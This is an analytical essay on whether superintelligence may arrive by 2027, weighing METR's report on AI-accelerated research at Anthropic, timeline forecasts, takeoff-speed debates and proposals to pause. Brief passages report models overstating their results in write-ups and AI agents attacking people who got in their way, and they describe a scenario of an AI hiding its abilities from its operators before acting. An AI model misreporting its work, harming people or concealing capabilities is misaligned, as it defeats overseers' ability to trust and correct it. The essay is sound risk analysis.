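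In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a doubling matters more than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. She inferred from overall progress how much help researchers must be getting.

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
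2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power grows as before, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of two to three.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up researchers need today is ten times.

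In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra found the match surprisingly good. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. In METR's May survey (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

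Code output gives a lower estimate. In July, METR (2026) started from the eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that the researcher is now about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Working backward from 2.8 through Cotra's first two steps gives overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before. The true number for October could well be higher, because this estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding and uses code figures from the spring. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

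For a forecast of the next year, possible bottlenecks matter even more than the current pace. A shortage of computing power for experiments, for example, could stop the pace from rising further. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, so the public has less evidence about bottlenecks than about the current pace.

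### The mathematical results

The mathematical evidence has no such gap, because anyone with the right training can check a proof. Two results from October show how advanced the work had become.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Many other results in computer science assumed the hypothesis. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, described how the proof came with a computer-checked version and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation. One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

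Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two other standard assumptions. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no method could run much faster than in time proportional to the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that this was false, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992.

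These results undermine one common reason for expecting a long wait, the belief that AI can only solve problems whose answers people already know. They also came from two companies, so they don't depend on one unusual model. And because designing algorithms is part of AI research, the results are more relevant to Christiano's forecast than a proof in geometry would be.

But the mathematical results don't show that AI can improve AI quickly. The new exponent for 3SUM overturns a long-held assumption, yet on a list of a million numbers it cuts the work by only about 1%, ignoring the method's fixed overhead. A new training method is useful only if it works on real hardware with real data, and finding out can take days of expensive computing. A model therefore can't test thousands of large training runs the way it can test thousands of ideas against a proof checker. The results support Christiano's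 view that AI has the necessary intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the remaining work will take.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

METR's report also changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

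They estimated that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. They used several methods to estimate dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
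| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only cases where AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's help stops growing, so it reaches its 2027 date without self-reinforcing acceleration. The date still depends on the recent pace being real and on research judgment improving steadily.

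The last row is harder to trust. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, so either the model or METR's measurement may be wrong. They kept the model and threw out the cases that didn't match METR's figure. They also looked for why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. If they also require AI to have made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, the model gives a later date.

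Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence by mid-November 2027 is slightly below that range, but his deadline is six weeks earlier and superintelligence is a somewhat higher bar. The agreement adds little to his case because Lifland and colleagues called METR's report their biggest single source and Christiano also cited it, so an error in the report would affect both estimates.

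### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The most damaging alternative explanation came from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts that a pseudonymous LessWrong writer began in 2024. nostalgebraist observed that the best AI models' rate of improvement had already doubled once, in the second half of 2024. The doubling followed the introduction of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Nobody credited it to AI helping with research, because AI agents were not yet good enough.

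Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, with a sudden doubling and then a steady climb. On this view, the simplest reading is that Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training about a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, without a second speedup at the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

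METR's account of late 2025 is compatible with this, since METR also thought that factors other than AI mattered a great deal then. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why Anthropic was still moving at the faster pace a year later. METR credited AI with most of that, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. Readers who trust METR have grounds to prefer its explanation, but the public data alone can't rule out nostalgebraist's.

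The data may also contain a one-time jump. Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that its rate did not lastingly change. Scores for internal models make that argument hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. That would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one.

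The cause of Anthropic's speedup matters more to the forecast than its exact size. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, it may stay at its new pace for years. If its models are doing a growing share of the research, better models should speed up that research further. Christiano's one-in-three chance is much easier to justify in the second case.

### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI's test

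In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the lab's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

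This is good evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without getting better models any sooner, which weakens any argument based on code output alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier essay, similarly put the speed-up in engineering work at 1.6 times but the speed-up in overall AI progress at only about 1.15 times.

The same essay suggests that the two companies may differ because Google DeepMind got much less help from AI, as its models were substantially worse at coding, machine learning research and working as agents. If so, Google DeepMind may simply be behind Anthropic, and its steady progress in October is weak evidence about what Anthropic can do next year. A forecast of the first superintelligence depends on the fastest company, so slow progress at one lab can't refute it.

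Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, later gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or "major factor" may describe help that had not yet affected the lab's index. An interview remark without figures should count for less than the October measurements. Christiano could not have relied on the interview, which was published two weeks after he spoke.

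Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can do original AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

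An earlier experiment found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These findings fit METR's better than they may seem to. People can make much faster progress when AI writes their code and runs their experiments, even if it produces few good research ideas. Anthropic's best internal models may also be ahead of the ones Epoch AI tested. Two newer models did better on Epoch's task, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't fully solve it.

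The tests are a more serious problem for the next step in the forecast. A superhuman AI researcher must come up with ideas like the one the models missed and judge its own results honestly enough for others to build on them. Going from 15% of a human method's gain to better than the best human researchers within about a year would be an enormous improvement, though not an absurd one given how fast AI went from school contests to research mathematics. One task and two models can't establish how far AI has to go, but Epoch AI's result is a reason to keep the one-year probability well below 50%, as Christiano did.

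### Slowing revenue growth

Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. The slowdown was recent. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But by the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune. Fortune added that OpenAI describes its revenue as rapidly growing.

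The question especially challenges Christiano because in 2023 he named growth in AI's economic value as evidence that would change his forecast. By that test, a slowdown should have made him expect superintelligence later.

His 2026 scenario addresses this, because in it a model can speed up research inside a company months before it earns anything from customers. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness because, as Todd notes, competition from free models probably keeps prices below what the systems are worth to their users.

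But if, as that answer implies, slow revenue growth doesn't count against a one-year forecast, then fast growth can't count much in its favour. Christiano then loses a source of evidence that outsiders can check without a company's permission, and must rely more on internal data of the kind Anthropic redacted. Still, two flat months at one company are weak evidence about AI as a whole, and even Patel, who raised the problem, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

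### Lower forecasts

Ege Erdil gives a chance of around 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, or about 10% a year from November 2026. Christiano gives one in three for the coming year, which would imply about 58% over the 26 months to 2029 if the yearly chance held steady. They are forecasting similar enough events that the gap reflects a real disagreement.

Someone can reject Christiano's timeline in favor of Erdil's lower number and still see a takeover risk far higher than most people would accept from, say, a power plant. Christiano's one-year figures imply at least about a 30% risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Multiplying that by Erdil's 10% gives a 3% chance of takeover in the next year at full speed, which is roughly midway between 1% and 10% in relative terms.

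Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the recent forecasts but objects to how people reached them. He thinks the evidence had been visible for months and that many of those now revising their timelines should have done so earlier. Anthropic had published its figures on code output by the summer. In late September, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He found it surprising that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

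Outsiders had reason to wait for METR. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. An outside check on such figures is more useful than another company statement, even when the numbers turn out similar.

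The complaint applies only partly to Christiano, who was already warning of a near-term loss of control in September. But if most of the evidence was available by then, his 4% estimate for the next year should already have reflected it. METR's report would then justify only a modest rise, perhaps to 5% or 6%. A rise to 10% would make sense only if he had learned much more from the report, or from October's mathematics, than Mowshowitz thinks they contained.

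Mowshowitz also worries that some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. If he means 45%, Christiano's one-in-three estimate would require nearly three-quarters of those cases to produce superintelligence by mid-November 2027. That is possible if automated research leads to superintelligence within weeks or a few months, but if it takes longer, many of those cases would miss that date.

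## What he kept and what he changed about takeoff

Christiano was known for years for defending a slow takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes him as having taken over the gradualist side of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This sounds like a reversal, but how far his view has changed depends on what he meant by "slow".

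### The 2018 thesis

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the start of its first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now grows about 3% a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year, more than China managed in its best years of industrialisation. Even Christiano's slow takeoff therefore included a stage in which the whole world grew faster than any large economy ever has. He thought AI that could produce 50% growth would probably come years before AI that could produce 100% growth, rather than months or decades. He also warned that people could easily fail to respond in so short a time.

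Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier definitions. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone would probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an incredibly intelligent one. He thought the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power as the smarter one. Incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and most people were probably alarmed.

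Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing selects for it. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expected it to improve more smoothly.

Christiano had considerable doubt about this view. Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. In another exchange, Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at 30%, and the chance of the more extreme jump that Yudkowsky expected at perhaps 10% to 20%.

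### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had commented on it passage by passage in a chat. Yudkowsky forecast that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, without people first seeing a year of explosive growth.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would always be a slightly worse AI if one looked hard enough. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its builders had a pile that was almost critical. But he denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect.

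Some abilities matter only once they are nearly complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because its operators would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act, so a small gain in ability could produce a large and sudden change in behaviour.

He also expected the economy to absorb AI slowly. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer the main obstacle to getting vaccines to people. This expectation has held up. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but its effect on world output is still small.

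Finally, Yudkowsky argued that people have no experience of a mind that can copy itself and experiment on its own code. In his example, a company uses an AI internally to help with experiments, and a later generation of the AI works on its own successor. The staff are excited by the results and give it ten times as much computing power. At some point the AI works out that it should hide its abilities from people. He stressed that this was only one of many possible routes. It has a lot in common with Christiano's 2026 scenario, in which the decisive steps also happen inside a company.

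Christiano and Yudkowsky took up the question again that November. Christiano's replies were mostly about how technologies develop in general. He expected few giant jumps in crowded fields, and he thought that a field worth a lot of money usually becomes crowded. He therefore expected the research that leads to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. He agreed with Yudkowsky that his own view depended on this. A big AI application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would have seriously challenged it.

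So far Christiano has been right to disagree with Yudkowsky, who thought the decisive advance might well come from an area that few people had worked on for a couple of years. The strongest systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which several of the world's richest companies had been competing on for years. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled also describes a change of pace in that crowded field, not a leap by an unknown group.

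In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, posted on LessWrong in June 2022, Christiano conceded that AI would probably go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months. But he rejected the idea of a special threshold at which AI becomes able to improve itself. He expected AI systems to do research much as humans do, and to get better at it gradually. He thought it mostly unjustified to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI could make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research.

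In his 2026 scenario, AI may become good at building better AI before it becomes good at anything else, which is close to the order he criticised there. Christiano does not appear to have said that he changed his mind on this point, so the shift is an inference from comparing the two accounts. The shift is also only partial, because he still describes self-improvement as a research programme that companies automate step by step, with no single threshold.

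### What he expected after human level in 2023

In his October 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano allowed a couple of years between AI that does human jobs and a Dyson sphere, but only weeks or months once AI could do all human cognitive work. The figures are consistent because he thought AI labour would be worth a lot compared with human labour well before AI could do everything a human can. So his 2023 forecast already had a very fast final stage, after a longer period in which AI did much of the world's work.

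Christiano was less sure than some of his colleagues that better software alone could drive a takeoff. He gave it a 20% or 30% chance, and guessed that Carl Shulman, a researcher who had described a very fast takeoff of this kind on Patel's podcast, would give it about 60%. Humans and AI might have complementary abilities for a while, which would make the takeoff more gradual. Software improvements might also become so hard to find that progress had to wait for more chips and electricity. He was about 50-50 on whether a software-only intelligence explosion was possible at all.

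His 2026 forecast implies a higher chance of a rapid software-driven takeoff. Christiano had told Patel that AI companies could increase their computing power another tenfold or hundredfold by taking over existing chip production, but that going further would mean years of delay. Superintelligence within a year would therefore have to come largely from better software. If he gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance in the coming year alone, the chance he gives such a takeoff at any date must be higher than that, unless he thinks current systems are so close to superintelligence that ordinary progress would get them there.

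### The feedback loop

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano said his main worry "for the very short term" was the increasing automation of AI development, which he expects to rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of research labour. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divided this feedback into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026) and asked what can be learned about each from METR's findings at Anthropic.

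1. More capable models do more and better research work. Anthropic's research labour grew a great deal over a period in which its models gained only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.
2. More research labour raises total research effort, but only up to a point, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps by itself. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had assumed.
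3. More research effort makes models more capable, although good ideas get harder to find. Part of the recent speedup seems to have come from progress getting easier, so Davidson thinks this stage is a bit stronger too.

Davidson points out that the speedup still matters if AI added little labour, because the existing research effort must then have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third stage. This doesn't follow if the speedup came from something else, such as more hiring or more compute for experiments. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it did, and considers compute for experiments a likely driver. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because training and experiments are separate uses of compute.

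Progress accelerates only if the three stages together are strong enough. Suppose better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If those researchers double the software's efficiency again in less time than the last doubling took, progress speeds up. If they take the same time, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if they take longer, it slows down.

Rough figures from Christiano and Cotra put the loop almost exactly at the break-even point. Neither of them combined the figures this way.

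- Cotra assumed that labour and experimental computing matter about equally. Doubling the labour while computing stays fixed then raises total effort by a factor of 1.4 (√2).
- Christiano told Patel in 2023 that one could argue that each doubling of research effort had made algorithms about four times as efficient. Efficiency would then grow with the square of effort.
- Squaring √2 gives 2, so twice the labour produces one more doubling of efficiency, and the cycle repeats at the same speed.

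Small changes to these assumptions determine whether the loop fades or accelerates. If a doubling of effort made algorithms only three times as efficient, twice the labour would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.7, and the loop would fade. If better software also made each AI researcher 50% more productive, labour would triple instead of doubling, efficiency would triple too, and the loop would accelerate. This sensitivity helps explain why Christiano was at 50-50 in 2023, and why a modest amount of new evidence could move him a long way.

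A shortage of computing power could break the loop at two stages. If computing for experiments were scarce, thousands of AI researchers with good ideas would have to queue to test them, which would weaken the second stage. Davidson finds it plausible that this would cap progress at several times today's pace. The third stage could also fail, because some algorithmic improvements may work only in larger training runs. If companies could not keep enlarging those runs, they might stop finding such improvements.

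Christiano had made a similar point to Patel. He said that every couple of years researchers had been working at a much larger scale than before, and that much of their effort went into learning how to use it. Past progress therefore overstates what research could achieve with fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* also named fixed hardware as a major obstacle, but concluded that the feedback from AI improving AI was probably strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might lead to dramatically better ones within months.

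Tadepalli questions the later step from automated AI research to superintelligence. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, but a superhuman AI researcher might still not be better than humans at nearly everything. Reaching that level may require data from other fields, which nobody can collect just by running more experiments in a data centre. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not settled on a view. If it is true, AI research could be almost fully automated in 2027 without producing the superintelligence that Christiano fears.

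Davidson now thinks the loop is more likely to accelerate than he used to believe, but says it "could still go either way". He is less confident than Lifland and colleagues, who wrote in their headline that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if that progress never became self-accelerating.

### Cotra's extrapolation

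Cotra went further than Davidson, arguing that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She compared the tenfold speed-up she estimated for Anthropic's researchers to each of them working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She doubted that any amount of hiring could have sped up the company's research as much. Better models would speed the researchers up again, so they would build the next models sooner.

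The forecast depends on how strongly progress "compounds", as the table below illustrates with invented rates. In every row, AI starts out improving at twice its old pace. The rows differ in how much progress, measured in years at the old pace, it takes to double the pace again.

| Progress needed to double the pace again | Progress in the next 12 months | Time to make six years' worth of progress |
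|---|---|---|
| The pace never doubles again | 2 years' worth | 36 months |
| 4 years' worth | 2.5 years' worth | 22 months |
| 2 years' worth | 3.4 years' worth | 15 months |
| 1 year's worth | No limit on paper | 9 months |

In the last row, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months, which only means that some physical limit would intervene first. The third row is closest to METR's finding that Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress while the pace roughly doubled. If that pattern continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year only if it was less than about three and a half years away at the old pace.

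That pattern may not continue. AI was probably not the only cause of the first doubling, and the next one might take more progress than the last. By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Her extrapolation is a good reason to take a one-year forecast seriously, and Christiano's estimate of one in three is reasonable given these doubts. He has not said whether he used her extrapolation.

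### Whether the 2018 thesis survives

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano made three claims that people often treat as one. He expected that AI would improve continuously, that there would be clear warning signs before the most dangerous systems, and that AI would transform the economy before those systems arrived.

He has given no sign of dropping the first of these. In an intelligence explosion that takes six months, AI still passes through every intermediate level of ability, as a company trains one somewhat better model after another. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares the takeoff in an earlier model of Davidson's to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. In that model, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted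 by economic value, to all of them, and became significantly superhuman within another year.

Warning signs have also appeared. AI agents have attacked people and systems that got in their way. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. But while Christiano expected in 2018 that policymakers would have several years to understand and respond to AI, he now thinks someone should be checking whether there are three months left.

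Yudkowsky had doubted that warnings would help much. He pointed to Covid, when rich countries let regulators work at their usual pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. Christiano's 2026 worry that institutions may not notice trouble in time, or may respond badly, is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than his own 2018 essay was.

The economic claim looks least likely to hold. World growth would have to rise immediately and enormously for a four-year doubling of world output to finish by the time superintelligence arrives. The table is based on an assumed growth rate of 3% up to November 2026.

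| Superintelligence arrives | Four-year interval | Growth needed from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 2023 to 2027 | 83% in one year |
| November 2028 | 2024 to 2028 | 37% a year for two years |
| November 2029 | 2025 to 2029 | 25% a year for three years |
| November 2030 | 2026 to 2030 | 19% a year for four years |

Current growth figures show no sign that any of this is about to happen. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, the economy will almost certainly still look much like today's.

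The 2018 prediction could still come true as worded, because Christiano compared two periods of economic growth and did not mention when superintelligence would arrive. Superintelligence might arrive in 2027, and a shortage of factories and power stations might then hold world growth to 20% a year until 2031. The four-year doubling would come first, as he predicted, but people would already have faced the most dangerous systems without the preparation time that made the order of events matter.

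The growth rate of AI output also affects which doubling comes first. A commenter under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* modelled an economy in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as humans do. By then AI has already doubled the economy over about four years, so the four-year doubling comes first. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans, and total output has risen by only about a quarter in the preceding four years.

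The dividing line is slightly above threefold annual growth, and recent revenue figures fall on both sides of it. By Todd's count, the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, just slow enough for the four-year doubling to come first, and 4.7-fold in 2025, which is too fast. Revenue is only a rough guide to output, though, and its growth seems to have slowed since.

Christiano has not publicly withdrawn the 2018 thesis, but his recent estimates are hard to reconcile with its economic part. In 2021 he gave about a 30% chance that the faster doubling would come without the slower one. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027, which is already higher, and in nearly all of those cases the economy would not have been transformed first. His one-year figure roughly suggests a chance of around 70% over three years without a slowdown. If that is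 right, he should now think superintelligence is more likely than not to come before the economic transformation he once expected first.

The order Christiano originally expected is still possible if superintelligence takes longer. He limited his worry about automated research to the very short term, and a shortage of computing power or data could delay superintelligence into the late 2030s. AI would then have a decade to spread through ordinary work, and the four-year doubling of world output might come first.

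## Alignment, security and the chance of slowing down

If superintelligence arrives before AI has transformed the economy, people will have had little practice with powerful AI, and the outcome will depend on whether they can control it or stop developing it in time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three abilities that safe development requires: making each new level of AI capability safe, judging how risky it is, and holding back when necessary. Since 2023, Christiano's position has changed least on making new capabilities safe and most on holding back.

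### How hard alignment is

In June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that people mostly did not know how hard alignment was, and that no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He saw the approach as roughly to learn more and improve the methods if alignment turned out to be a real problem. He would have preferred a plan that at least looked workable on paper, in case the problem was severe and arrived quickly. He was just as unsure in April 2023.

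According to Patel, Christiano thought in November 2026 that no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Developers can try to stop models from earning high scores by cheating, and can build better systems for grading the models' work. He expected these measures to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

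The two assessments are closer than they sound, since a plan without a particularly high chance of working may well have less than even odds. The main difference is how much time is left to revise the plan. In 2022 Christiano could still hope for years, but an intelligence explosion might leave only months. He may also be a little disappointed with the research. In 2021 he put the odds of finding an alignment algorithm that looked sound on paper at 50-50. He set no deadline, but five more years without such an algorithm should make a forecaster slightly more pessimistic.

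Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is similarly worried. In a September post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence and that developers are not clearly on track to have one.

Christiano was already counting on AI to help with alignment in 2022. He expected AI systems to suggest ideas, spot problems and propose fixes well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He argued that people would not need to be able to produce the solutions themselves, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He did concede part of Yudkowsky's objection, that if humans can't solve alignment, it is unclear why AI systems would.

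METR's estimate suggests that the doubling has now roughly happened at Anthropic, so by this argument alignment research should be speeding up too. But the estimate covers only work that someone can grade, and nobody can easily grade whether a system will stay honest once it is powerful enough to ignore its developers. If AI speeds up gradable work much more than other work, AI capabilities will advance faster than alignment. Christiano does not appear to have made this point, but it is a reason to expect less from AI's help than he did in 2022.

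### The 2023 case for scaling policies

In 2023 Christiano's main proposal for slowing down was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to stop at set danger levels unless safeguards are in place. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as a statement of how capable an AI the developer can safely handle with its current protections, and what conditions would make it too dangerous to continue. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

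Christiano had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies and was promoting it. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he agreed that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, but thought that even early ones made a pause more likely. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected stronger signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and realistic requirements to lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause once their protections were clearly inadequate. He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and follow them.

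One reader called the tenfold figure "wild". The reader doubted that a pause of a few years would achieve much if alignment was very hard. The reader also guessed that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew that forecast in March 2026. Christiano replied in the comments that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He was also assuming international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. He thought that if safety concerns had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years, a high effort to solve the problem might be 1,000 times larger than a low one. If even that failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that people could hold off for many more years. The reader moved towards his view, but still expected strong regulation to reduce the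 risk by only about a fifth.

Christiano's April 2023 figures imply that he expected realistic efforts to reduce the risk of takeover by a factor of three or four; the tenfold cut was never his forecast. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that much better preparation and understanding might only halve his estimate of the expected loss, from 10% to 5%.

He also thought that if the world were united on minimizing catastrophic risk, a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly more than scaling policies would, especially if it also stopped production of some computing hardware. But he did not call for a pause. He considered the current risk low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue, provided it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk. He had written in 2022 that not building powerful AI would take a kind of geopolitical coordination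 that had often failed even when the stakes were obvious.

### Why he wants developers to pause now

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel he thought companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now," in a passage Constantin quotes. He meant the algorithms for both pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and reinforcement learning.

1. Security at the leading companies is weak. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms.
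2. Better algorithms are therefore likely to reach rivals. Such ideas spread loosely even without theft, and a spy could quickly steal them.
3. A developer may need to slow down during an intelligence explosion because its systems are getting out of control. If China has stolen the models or the methods, it can race ahead while the developer waits, so slowing down becomes very costly.
4. Companies should therefore fix their security before they improve their algorithms further. He thought this would take at least months, and possibly six to 12.

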